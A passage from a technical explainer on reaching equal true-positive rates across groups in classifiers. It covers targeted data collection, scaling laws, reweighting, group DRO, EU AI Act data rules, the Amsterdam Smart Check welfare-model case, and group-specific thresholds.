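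| Goodreads reviews | Rating from 1 to 5 | History books, fantasy books | 50,000 |
| Online courses | Student earns a certificate | At most secondary schooling, more schooling | 3,897 |
| Adult income | Earns over $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 |

Average error changed little across the middle range of group shares, but the errors of individual groups often changed considerably. Average error rose sharply only at the extremes, such as when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the photographs, or older patients less than 20% of the skin images. In another test, groups with a small share sometimes lost more accuracy when the model had group membership as an input, probably because it had to learn group-specific rules from few records.

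The fitted constants differ so much between datasets that there is no general figure for how many records are enough. For the photographs, p was about 0.5 and t about zero, so only a group's own images helped it. For older skin patients, p was 0.20, so halving the reducible part of the error would take 32 times as many images. In Adult, the number of women's records had almost no separate effect, and the total number of records mattered much more. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that deleting 80% of the women's records barely widened the TPR gap. The exponents also varied between groups, although the formula for the best allocation assumes they are equal. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the estimates literally, because quite different constants can fit the same results.

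They also tested whether weighting, which gives records from a scarce group more influence in training, could replace collecting more data. Weighting helped most when a group had very few records, but it helped less than a good allocation would have. On the two image datasets, minimising the worst group's error worked better than weighting groups to match the population. Population weights had almost no effect on the random forests trained on Adult and the course data, and made the book-rating model worse. A developer who can still influence collection therefore shouldn't rely on weights to make up for a badly planned sample.

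More data can also worsen performance. The SONIC study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images in the full skin collection, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving them out raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies. The law can't represent this because it assumes that extra records never hurt.

### Planning from a pilot sample

A developer can estimate the constants from a small first sample and use them to plan the rest of the collection. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the book reviews. They drew 2,500 reviews of each genre, trained on subsets of different sizes and mixes, fitted the law, and chose the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. They then drew a new sample of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews in that mix and trained a model on it.

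At every sample size, the planned mix had a lower average worst-genre error over ten repetitions than population shares or an equal split. It didn't raise the average error across genres. But the recommended mix was unstable. One genre's share ranged from almost zero to 4% for a new sample of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for 40,000 reviews, eight times the pilot's size.

A developer has only one pilot, so refitting the law on resamples of it is worthwhile before spending money on more data. If the recommended shares vary widely across resamples, the developer can collect a modest batch at a compromise share and fit again. Extrapolating to twice the pilot's size is much safer than extrapolating to eight times.

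### From error to true-positive rates

The scaling law predicts error or loss, but a lower error doesn't guarantee a higher TPR. To plan for equality of opportunity, the developer should fit the curve to each group's miss rate, 1 − TPR, and count positives as well as records. In the 50-feature example, B's TPR was much lower when only 10 of its 50 records came from repayers. If one in ten people in a group is positive, the developer needs about 1,250 randomly chosen records to get 125 positives.

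Collecting extra positives is cheaper but makes the base rate look higher than it is. If the lender doubled the number of B's repayers in a representative sample and left its defaulters alone, B's threshold would fall to −0.35, its TPR would rise to 91% and its FPR to 26%. The developer must therefore record how much it oversampled positives and correct for this in training.

Developers also need separate positives for the test sample. Detecting a 5-point gap in true positive rates takes about 1,000 positives per group, often far more than training requires. If the collection budget covers only training records, the developer won't be able to tell whether the spending helped.

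### Sampling next from the worst-off group

Instead of fixing the mix in advance, a developer can let the model's errors decide which group to sample next. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, proposed this procedure:

1. Set aside some labelled comparison records from every group, and start with any initial model.
2. Measure the current model's loss on each group's comparison records.
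3. Draw a new labelled record from the group with the highest loss, and adjust the model slightly to fit it better.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then use the average of the model's parameters over all the steps.

The aim is the lowest possible loss for the worst-off group, known as min-max fairness. For models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, Abernethy and colleagues prove that after T steps

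expected worst-group loss ≤ lowest achievable worst-group loss + WL/√T + 2R.

Here W limits how far the parameters can move, L limits how steeply the loss can change, and R is the error in measuring group losses from the comparison records. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the middle term. R depends mainly on the group with the fewest comparison records, so a small group needs enough of them for the procedure to reliably identify it as the worst off.

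In tests on drug use (1,885 records, grouped by country) and crime rates (1,994 communities, grouped by majority race), loss fell for the worst group and typically rose for the others. Both tests measured results on the training data. A larger test used 101,766 records to predict whether diabetes patients would return to hospital. The procedure drew 32 records at a time and improved results on held-out patients for the two oldest age groups. Drawing records in batches matters in practice because a lender can't wait for one loan to mature before choosing the next applicant to follow.

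Sampling from the group with the highest measured loss can go wrong early on, when a few lucky records make a difficult group look easy. In *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021) add to each group's loss a margin that shrinks as the group's records accumulate, and sample from the group with the highest total. They also sample from any group that has fallen below a minimum count. In their simulations, the version without such exploration often settled on the wrong mix of groups.

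For common types of classifier, Shekhar and colleagues prove that the excess loss of the worst group shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and that no method can improve on that rate in general. The proof assumes that the best model for one group does worse on every other group. Abernethy and colleagues object that this assumption often fails in practice, and Shekhar and colleagues' own results on the Adult dataset support this objection. Accuracy in that dataset was lowest for white men. It approached 80.5% under every sampling scheme, about the most a logistic regression can achieve for them, so adaptive sampling helped only while the sample was small.

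Adaptive sampling did better on face images labelled by sex. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up 14% of the images, and adaptive sampling clearly beat both equal shares and the dataset's natural mix. A variant also tracks whether new records are still improving a group's accuracy, and can shift sampling to another group when they are not. On artificial data built so that the worst group stops improving, this variant raised the other group's accuracy by 4 points without lowering the worst group's.

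For equality of opportunity, the procedure can collect from the wrong group. In Adult, it would collect more data from white men, although high-earning women have the lower TPR. In the running example with one shared threshold and x higher by 1 in B, it would sample from B until the groups' errors matched. That happens when the sample is balanced, and balancing the sample widened the TPR gap. Measuring loss only on positives would not fix this, because approving everybody would minimise that loss. A developer who uses TPR to choose which group to sample also has to limit false positives, and neither proof covers that case.

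Newer work has extended the mathematics of adaptive collection, but for simpler tasks than classification. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, choose the next group to sample by how variable its outcomes might be, to estimate every group's average well. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) gives a method for planning how much data to buy from several sources with different prices and different mixes of groups. The method assumes that people from the same group have the same distribution of outcomes in every source. That assumption fails for the lender's files because B's repayers are missing from them.

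### Synthetic records for scarce groups

If real records are hard to get, a developer can train a generative model on the available ones and use it to produce artificial records for the scarce group. Whether this helps depends on where the extra information comes from. Suppose the lender has ten records from B, fits a bell curve to its five repayers and another to its five defaulters, and draws a thousand artificial applicants from them. The threshold fitted to those thousand would be almost the same as the one fitted to the original ten, with the same sampling error, because the artificial applicants add no information about B.

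A generator can add information about B if it has learned from other groups or datasets and what it learned holds for B. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) studies how the choice affects the TPR gap. It treats each combination of group and label separately, distinguishes ideal extra records from generated ones, and evaluates the classifier on the true distribution in both cases.

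The most encouraging evidence comes from medical images. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) pretrained chest X-ray classifiers on synthetic images before training them on real ones. Performance improved in every demographic subgroup, and the under-diagnosis gap between groups narrowed on all datasets. In one comparison, the paper's overall fairness gap shrank by 25.4% on CheXpert, 20.0% on the NIH images and 5.5% on MIMIC. The MIMIC change, from 0.110 to 0.104, is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

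*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) found both a benefit and a danger in using synthetic images. It added 40,000 demographically balanced synthetic slices to real ones and scored the classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Training data | Average score | Score in the worst subgroup |
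|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| All real slices and 40,000 synthetic ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |

With only 500 real slices, adding the same synthetic images made performance worse, because the ways they differed from real images outweighed the small amount of real data. Developers would most want augmentation to work when they have this little real data. Even the best score for the worst-performing subgroup is poor.

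*MedEqualizer* (2025) uses generators to add synthetic records to every demographic combination with fewer than 150 patient records, and reports better demographic balance. Balance alone isn't evidence of success, so a developer needs to know whether the scarce group's TPR improved on real people held out of training. If there are too few of them to measure it, adding synthetic records to the test set won't help, since they would only show how well the classifier handles the generator's output.

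### What more records can't fix

If x predicts less well in B, an adaptive sampler would keep sampling from B because B's loss stays the highest, even though more records can't help. Rolf and colleagues therefore suggest that a recommended share far above a group's population share is a reason to look for better features or a better model. Mislabelled records do harm because they reinforce the same error in the model. Abernethy and colleagues similarly note that min-max fairness assumes accurate labels and will otherwise reproduce the biases in them.

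When B's repayers are missing from the files, the lender needs records from another source. Tracing even a random half of the missing repayers would move B's threshold from 0.69 to 0.23 and raise its TPR from 62% to 78%.

Collecting more data can also harm the people in the records. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can place a group under extra surveillance or bypass its consent. It also draws on a larger share of a small group's members. If B makes up 5% of a population of 100,000, a sample with 2,000 people from B includes two in five of its members, while 8,000 people from A are about one in twelve. A developer should weigh these burdens against the expected gain in TPR, which the fitted curve can at least estimate.

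### What the EU AI Act requires and allows

The European Union's AI Act regulates data collection for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online text with the July 2026 amendments, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of the place and setting of use. Providers can meet these requirements by combining datasets. Providers must also examine where the data came from, what they are supposed to measure, whether there are enough of them, and which biases could lead to unlawful discrimination, then take measures against those biases.

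Article 10 sets no minimum number of records and no maximum TPR gap. It ties representativeness to the purpose of the system, which appears to allow deliberate oversampling of a minority. Ceccon and colleagues criticise such rules for not defining what counts as a sufficient effort against bias. Technical standards should eventually make this more specific. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists a November 2026 draft of a European standard on managing bias. A companion standard will define measures of representativeness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*.

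Collecting by group means knowing who belongs to which group, and European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them. The AI Act's exception for correcting bias used to be Article 10(5), the number under which van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analysed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may now process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

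- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits re-use, applies strong security such as pseudonymisation, and documents and restricts access;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

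The new article extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor, and early deletion could make tests harder to repeat.

Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the duties in Article 10 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

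## Reweighting and resampling the data already held

Tracing missing repayers takes time, and a lender may never find them. A developer can instead change how much each existing record counts in training. An importance weight multiplies a record's contribution to the total error the learning algorithm minimises, so a weight of 4 works like four copies of the record.

### Weights by group, and by group and label

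The simplest scheme gives every record in group g the weight

w(g) = g's share of the target population / g's share of the training sample.

A finer scheme takes the label y into account as well:

w(g, y) = population share of people in g with label y / their share of the training sample.

Suppose the lender once had records of 500 repayers and 500 defaulters from each group, in the same proportions as its applicants, and then lost 375 of group B's repayers. Of the remaining 1,625 records, 625 come from B. B makes up 50% of applicants but 38% of the records, so its group weight is 1.30, and A's is 0.81. B's defaulters and repayers get the same weight, so repayers still account for only 20% of B's total weight. The threshold therefore stays at 0.69 and the TPR at 62%.

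Weighting by group can even do harm. If the model can't distinguish the groups, it fits one threshold to the pooled records, so giving B's records more weight also gives their distorted base rate more influence. The true positive rate then falls from 78% to 76% in both groups.

Weighting the records by group and label corrects for B's missing repayers. They are 25% of applicants but 7.7% of the records, so each gets a weight of 3.25, and every other record gets 0.81. Only the ratio between the two weights matters, and it is 4 because only one in four of B's original repayers is left on file. With these weights, B's base rate returns to 50%, its threshold to 0, its TPR to 84% and its FPR to 16%.

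Group weights suit a different problem, where one rule must serve two groups and the sample has too few people from one of them. Weighting then has the same effect as balancing the sample, which widened the TPR gap when x was higher by 1 in B, so a developer should still check how it changes the TPR.

The correction is only as accurate as the population figures used to set the weights. With a weight of 2 instead of 4, B's TPR would be only 74%. With a weight of 8, it would be 91%, and the FPR would be 26%.

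Reweighting also requires the repayers still on file to resemble the missing ones. If the files contain no repayer from group B with an x below 0.69, no weight can make the model approve anyone below that point, because any multiple of zero is zero. If the chance of being on file varies with the features, each person's weight must be based on their own chance of selection. Weighting can also fail when the data has wrong labels as well as missing records.

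### What weighting costs

Weighted records carry less information than the same total number of real ones. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where the sums run over all the records. B's 125 repayers with a weight of 4 and 500 defaulters with a weight of 1 add up to 1,000, but their effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,500, or 400.

If the lender places B's threshold halfway between the average x of B's repayers and the average x of its defaulters, the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as with 400 representative records. With all 1,000 records, it would be 0.03. The loss grows with the weights. If only 25 of B's 500 repayers had remained, each would need a weight of 20, and the 525 records would be equivalent to 95 representative ones.

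Developers sometimes cap large weights so that a few people don't dominate the fit. The cap makes the result more stable but corrects only part of the distortion. Capping the weight at 10 when it should be 20 would put B's threshold at 0.35 and its TPR at 74%.

Weights don't help much when the model has too few records of group B's repayers to learn to recognize them. With 50 features, 10 repayers and 40 defaulters, B's TPR was about 52% under a rule that already gave the two labels equal influence. Weights also don't make the test's estimate of the TPR more precise. With 125 repayers, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either side of 84%, whatever their weight.

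### Copying and discarding records

A developer can also oversample (repeat the scarce records) or downsample (discard some of the plentiful ones) instead of weighting records. Both can produce the same threshold as weighting.

| Treatment of group B's records | Repayers and defaulters used | Threshold | TPR in B | FPR in B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 125 and 500 | 0.69 | 62% | 5% | 625 |
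| Group weight | 125 and 500 | 0.69 | 62% | 5% | 625 |
| Repayers weighted by 4 | 125 and 500 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 400 |
| Four copies of each repayer | 500 and 500 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 400 |
| Three in four defaulters discarded | 125 and 125 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 250 |

Oversampling adds no information, because the 500 repayer records still describe only 125 people. It is useful when the software doesn't accept weights. The developer must separate the training and test records before copying any, or copies of the same record will end up in both, and a model that has memorised that record will appear to predict well.

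Downsampling wastes data but speeds up training. In the table, it discards 375 defaulters and reduces the effective sample size from 400 to 250. The loss matters little when the plentiful records number in the millions. A developer with fewer records can repeat the draw, keeping different defaulters each time, and average the resulting models.

### Weights that aim at equal rates

So far the weights have made the sample resemble the population. Other weighting schemes try to equalise the TPR directly. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, give each positive in group g the weight

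n₊ / (2 × n₊,g),

where n₊ is the number of positives in the training data and n₊,g is the number in group g. Negatives keep a weight of 1. In the lender's files, B's repayers get 2.5 and A's get 0.625.

The ratio between the two is again 4, but the total weight on repayers stays at 625, against 1,000 for defaulters, so each group appears to have a base rate of 38%. Both groups have a TPR of 78%, which satisfies equality of opportunity. The lender still refuses too many applicants who would repay, because its files as a whole contain too few repayers. To reach a TPR of 84%, it would need the population figures.

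Han and colleagues tested several schemes on BIOS, a collection of online biographies from which a model predicts which of 28 professions a person has. The gap below is the root mean square (a type of average) of the TPR gaps between men and women across all the professions.

| What the weights balance | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 16.0 points |
| Men and women overall | 82.3% | 15.6 points |
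| Men and women within each profession | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| Every combination of gender and profession | 74.7% | 7.4 points |

Balancing the genders overall barely helped, as expected from the running example. Balancing them within each profession removed about 40% of the gap and lowered accuracy by 3 points. The last scheme lowered accuracy much more because it also gave the rarest professions as much weight as the most common ones.

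A second experiment tested weighting with and without the writer's group as an input to the model. The models predicted the sentiment of tweets written in a style closer to African American English or to Standard American English. Before weighting, the TPR gap was 31 points without the group input and 65 points with it. When Han and colleagues added weights, the gap fell to 22 points without the input and 14 points with it. The group input appears to help once the data are balanced, but with unbalanced data it lets the model apply each group's distorted base rate to that group.

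These schemes treat a real difference between groups the same way they treat a sampling fault. Suppose the files are complete and only 20% of B's applicants would repay. Weighting B's repayers by 4 would still raise B's TPR from 62% to 84%, but it would also raise the share of B's approved borrowers who default from 23% to 43%. A lender might accept the extra defaults for the sake of equality of opportunity, but the weights would not be correcting the data.

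### Estimating the missing rate from a small clean sample

To choose a weight of 4, the lender must know that three in four repayers are missing. A small representative sample can supply this figure when no outside statistic exists. Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, study samples that contain every negative but only a share β of a group's positives. If the group's base rate is p in the representative sample and p_β in the biased one, then

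1/β = p(1 − p_β) / [p_β(1 − p)].

For group B this is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.5), which is 4.

The representative sample is used only to estimate each group's base rate, so it can be much smaller than a training sample. With 100 people from B, the estimated base rate would fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The corrected TPR would then be between 79% and 89%, up from 62%.

Diana and Tolbert suggest that such a sample could come from the open admissions programme at the City University of New York in the 1970s, which promised every high school graduate a college place. In other years, selective admission kept some students who might have succeeded out of the records.

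#### Overlapping groups

Estimating a separate rate for every combination of groups soon becomes impractical, because k overlapping groups produce up to 2^k combinations. Diana and Tolbert estimate one rate per group and combine them. A positive who belongs to two groups gets the weight

β₀ / (β₁ × β₂),

where β₀ is the share of all positives who reach the biased sample.

Suppose A and B contain the same number of people who would repay, half of them men and half women. The files include all of these men in A, half the women in A, a quarter of the men in B and an eighth of the women in B. They therefore include 18.75% of B, 31.25% of women and 46.875% of everyone who would repay. The formula gives B's women a weight of 0.46875 / (0.1875 × 0.3125) = 8, which is correct because the files include one in eight of them.

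It works less well for someone who belongs to only one of the listed groups. Diana and Tolbert list the disadvantaged groups but not their counterparts, so a man in B gets the weight for B as a whole, 5.3, instead of the 4 he needs. The developer can avoid this error by also estimating a rate for men and combining one rate for ethnicity with one for sex, which gives a weight of 0.46875 / (0.1875 × 0.625), or 4.

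Both versions assume that, among positives, group memberships are independent in both the population and the biased sample. If B's women are missing from the files for a reason that affects neither B's men nor A's women, the formula will underestimate the loss. The developer then has to estimate the loss for B's women separately.

Diana and Tolbert tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and an American employment dataset. They deleted positive examples at random rates that differed by group, kept a fifth of the training data intact to estimate those rates, and repeated the process 100 times. Logistic regression with the estimated weights was about as accurate as with unbiased data on Adult and the employment dataset, and slightly less accurate on COMPAS. The weights also generally performed better than random downsampling and SMOTE, an oversampling method that creates artificial records between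 neighbouring real ones.

The comparison favoured the weights because the other two methods only evened out group sizes and did not use the clean records. A fifth of Adult's training data is also several thousand records, enough to train a logistic regression without any biased data. The method is most useful when the clean sample is much smaller than that. The theory covers overall error and does not guarantee anything about TPR gaps, so a developer still has to measure them.

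### Why large networks can lose the effect of weights

Reweighting affects a model through the errors it still makes during training. A model with one threshold can't classify everyone correctly, so extra weight on B's repayers moves the threshold in their favour. A large neural network can often classify every training record correctly. Its loss on each record then approaches zero, so multiplying the loss on some records by 4 changes very little.

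Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found across a range of networks and datasets that weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded with further passes through the data as long as the network could separate the two classes. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, each restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it.

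Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on regularisation, because a developer who knows that the right weight is 4 cannot work out how strong a penalty would have the same effect. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained mathematically why the effect of the weights fades, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards once it has separated the classes. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises their result that the weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps, through the margin between the classes and the match between the sample and the population.

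Stopping training early is therefore one remedy, and a developer can choose when to stop by tracking group B's TPR on held-out records after each pass through the data. Copying B's repayers is no better than weighting them, because training a network again on a record it has memorised doesn't improve it. Downsampling is less vulnerable to memorisation, since the network can't memorise defaulters that the developer has removed.

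### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights during training, usually by raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Like Abernethy and colleagues' active sampling, it aims to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, but it uses the records already held.

The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. In the lender's files, B's error rate appears to be 11% and A's 16%. If the only groups are A and B, the method treats A as worse off and does not help B's repayers. If the developer makes four groups by combining ethnicity and label, B's repayers have the highest error rate, at 38%. The method then raises their weight until B's threshold reaches 0, where B's repayers and defaulters both have an error rate of 16%.

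The method equalises errors without needing the weight of 4, which is convenient when population figures are lacking. But it doesn't test whether the sample was wrong, so it would set the same threshold if only 20% of B's applicants would really repay.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared many ways of dividing four image and text datasets into groups, using both group DRO and resampling. Some groupings raised worst-group accuracy above that of ordinary training, while others lowered it and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

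Ordinary training leaves room for improvement. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports that its worst-group accuracy is 58% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 42% on the CheXpert X-rays. It is less clear whether group DRO and reweighting reliably do better. *Contextures* (2025) calls the practical results mixed and cites an argument that weighting looked better in earlier studies only because researchers had not tuned ordinary training properly. It also notes that both methods overfit easily and need early stopping or much stronger regularisation. The reason, as with fixed weights, is that once a network has memorised its training data, every group's training loss is close to zero and no group stands out as the worst.

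Newer methods try to avoid the problem by using weights in only part of the training. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives each training record its own weight, and records from minority groups tend to get higher weights. The method outperformed group DRO on worst-group accuracy although it needed fewer group labels. It beat an existing method that retrains only a network's last layer by an average of 1 point. The paper concluded that training the whole network on weighted data may not always be necessary. This makes sense, since a single layer has far fewer parameters to memorise the data with.

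Group DRO also assumes that the members of each group will be like those in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, by changing which species made up a minority group at test time. Most methods' worst-group accuracy fell considerably. Group DRO at first appeared to improve because the original data mislabelled three species of land bird as waterbirds. After the researchers corrected the labels, it did worse under the change, as expected.

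### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, shows what can happen when a developer reweights data that differ from the population in more than one way. As before, a positive is an application worth investigating. The city began designing the model in 2019 to replace the caseworker who first screens applications. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them.

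Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story from a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes because they might reveal ethnicity. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

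Over half of the records were positives, which was far too many given that caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. The records were also not a random sample of applicants, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. The city told Lighthouse Reports that the labels involved subjective judgement.

#### The first model

The first model had a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones (43.9% against 25.9%) and, according to the published figures, a higher true positive rate (59% against 44%). A higher recorded base rate tends to raise both, and the recorded base rates here were 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. We can't tell from these figures whether non-Dutch applicants really made more errors or caseworkers judged them more harshly.

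The city measured false positives as a share of all applicants in each group. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern, with Dutch nationals and women more likely to face a needless investigation.

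#### The weights

To correct the model, the city weighted the training records by nationality and label.

| Recorded label | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | Higher weight | Lower weight |
| Not worth investigating | Lower weight | Higher weight |

These weights weaken the link between nationality and the label. A standard method weights each group's positives by the overall base rate divided by the group's base rate, and its negatives by the overall share of negatives divided by the group's share. For two equally large groups with base rates of 60% and 47%, positives would get weights of about 0.89 and 1.14, and negatives 1.16 and 0.88. Both groups would then have a weighted base rate of 53.5%.

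The scheme brings the groups' base rates together but leaves them near one half, far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged. Correcting the sample would have required a much lower weight for every record labelled worth investigating, whatever the person's nationality.

After reweighting, the share of false positives, which was the city's chosen measure, was almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Among flagged applicants, the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share wrongly flagged also increased.

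Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned that the weights could leave women with a migration background worse off even if the average for migrants improved. The city went ahead, encouraged by internal tests in which the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

#### The pilot

The city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem was almost the same as under the manual process. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social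 affairs, stopped the project in late November. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

The threshold probably explains much of the increase in investigations. Suppose half of the training records were positive, the scores were correct for those records, and 7% of real applicants warranted investigation. A score of 0.56 represents odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Adjusting for the lower base rate multiplies those odds by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of warranting investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of 0.94.

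The true base rate is uncertain. The 7% is the share of people whom caseworkers flagged, and more than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The Participation Council, a city advisory body that included welfare recipients, said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. With a base rate of 3%, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of 4%. The calculation also assumes that positives and negatives looked the same in the training data as among ordinary applicants, which is doubtful when caseworkers picked the cases.

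A low base rate also produces many more false positives at the same error rates. If the first model's rates for Dutch applicants held for 1,000 people of whom 70 warranted investigation, it would flag about 270 people, about 240 of them wrongly. The pilot's results can't have been quite that bad, or the share of investigations that found a problem would have fallen sharply. Lighthouse Reports still concluded from the balance of errors that the threshold was too low, and pointed out that the city could easily have raised it.

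#### Why the bias changed direction

The threshold doesn't readily explain why Dutch applicants became the group with more wrongful flags. In the data behind the first model's figures, a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were blameless, so their false positive rate would have to be about 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants for the two groups to have equal results on the city's measure.

Most ordinary applicants in both groups have done nothing wrong, so the city's measure and the FPR are nearly equal for them. If the model's error rates had carried over to the pilot, non-Dutch applicants would again have been wrongly flagged more often. The opposite happened, so something else must have changed.

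Chance is one possible explanation for the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would then be a gap of 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 5. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the same ratio would give a gap of 5.5 points, with an interval from 1 to 10, and chance would be a poor explanation. The training sample was also small enough that a different set of 3,400 investigations could have produced a noticeably different model. Retraining on resampled records, as Cooper and colleagues did with other datasets, would have shown how much the gaps varied.

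The applicants may also have changed, since the earlier test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The judgements behind the labels may also explain the result, because the pilot reproduced the pattern found in the manual process. If investigators found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrongful. But human experts also checked the first model's flags, and that test showed the opposite pattern, so this explanation requires their standards to have changed between the test and the pilot.

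The design of the pilot makes these possibilities hard to separate. Enforcement staff checked each flagged application, while unflagged ones went to ordinary staff, who could refer them for investigation if they noticed a problem. If nobody noticed a problem in an unflagged application, the model's decision would count as correct, so the pilot gives little reliable information about the model's TPR. The model had also replaced manual screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications, according to Lighthouse Reports.

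In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports explains that privacy law kept it from seeing individual records, so it sent tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. The officials could not reproduce their original split between training and test data, and their figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in the city's bias report. The overall findings were the same, but these problems make it harder to tell exactly when the gaps changed.

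Smart Check is good evidence that equal rates on reweighted historical data may not last once a model is in use. It is weaker evidence that the weights caused the new bias, because the city never ran the original model on the pilot's applications for comparison.

Managers on the project wanted about another year of testing. Stopping the project returned Amsterdam to a manual process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. In a 2024 letter to councillors, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects its enforcement. Such random checks could also supply the small representative sample that Smart Check lacked, provided investigators judge every group by the same standard.

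## Equalising true-positive rates in training or by group thresholds

Weighting changes how much each record counts, which affects TPRs only indirectly. A developer can instead require equal TPRs, either by building the requirement into training or by setting a separate threshold for each group afterwards. Neither method needs the population figures that weights depend on, so both are useful when the records are skewed by an unknown amount. However, both will also close a gap that reflects a real difference between the groups.

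### Setting a threshold for each group

The method of Hardt and colleagues changes only the thresholds of a trained model. It needs the score, group and true label of each person in a held-out sample.

1. For each group, calculate the TPR and FPR at every possible threshold and plot one against the other. The result is the group's ROC curve.
2. Pick a target TPR and find the threshold at which each group reaches it. On the plot, a horizontal line at the target crosses each curve at that point.
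3. Add up the cost of the errors at those thresholds, then try other targets. The cost falls to a single lowest point and rises again, so a simple search finds the best target.
4. When the classifier is in use, apply to each applicant the threshold for their group.

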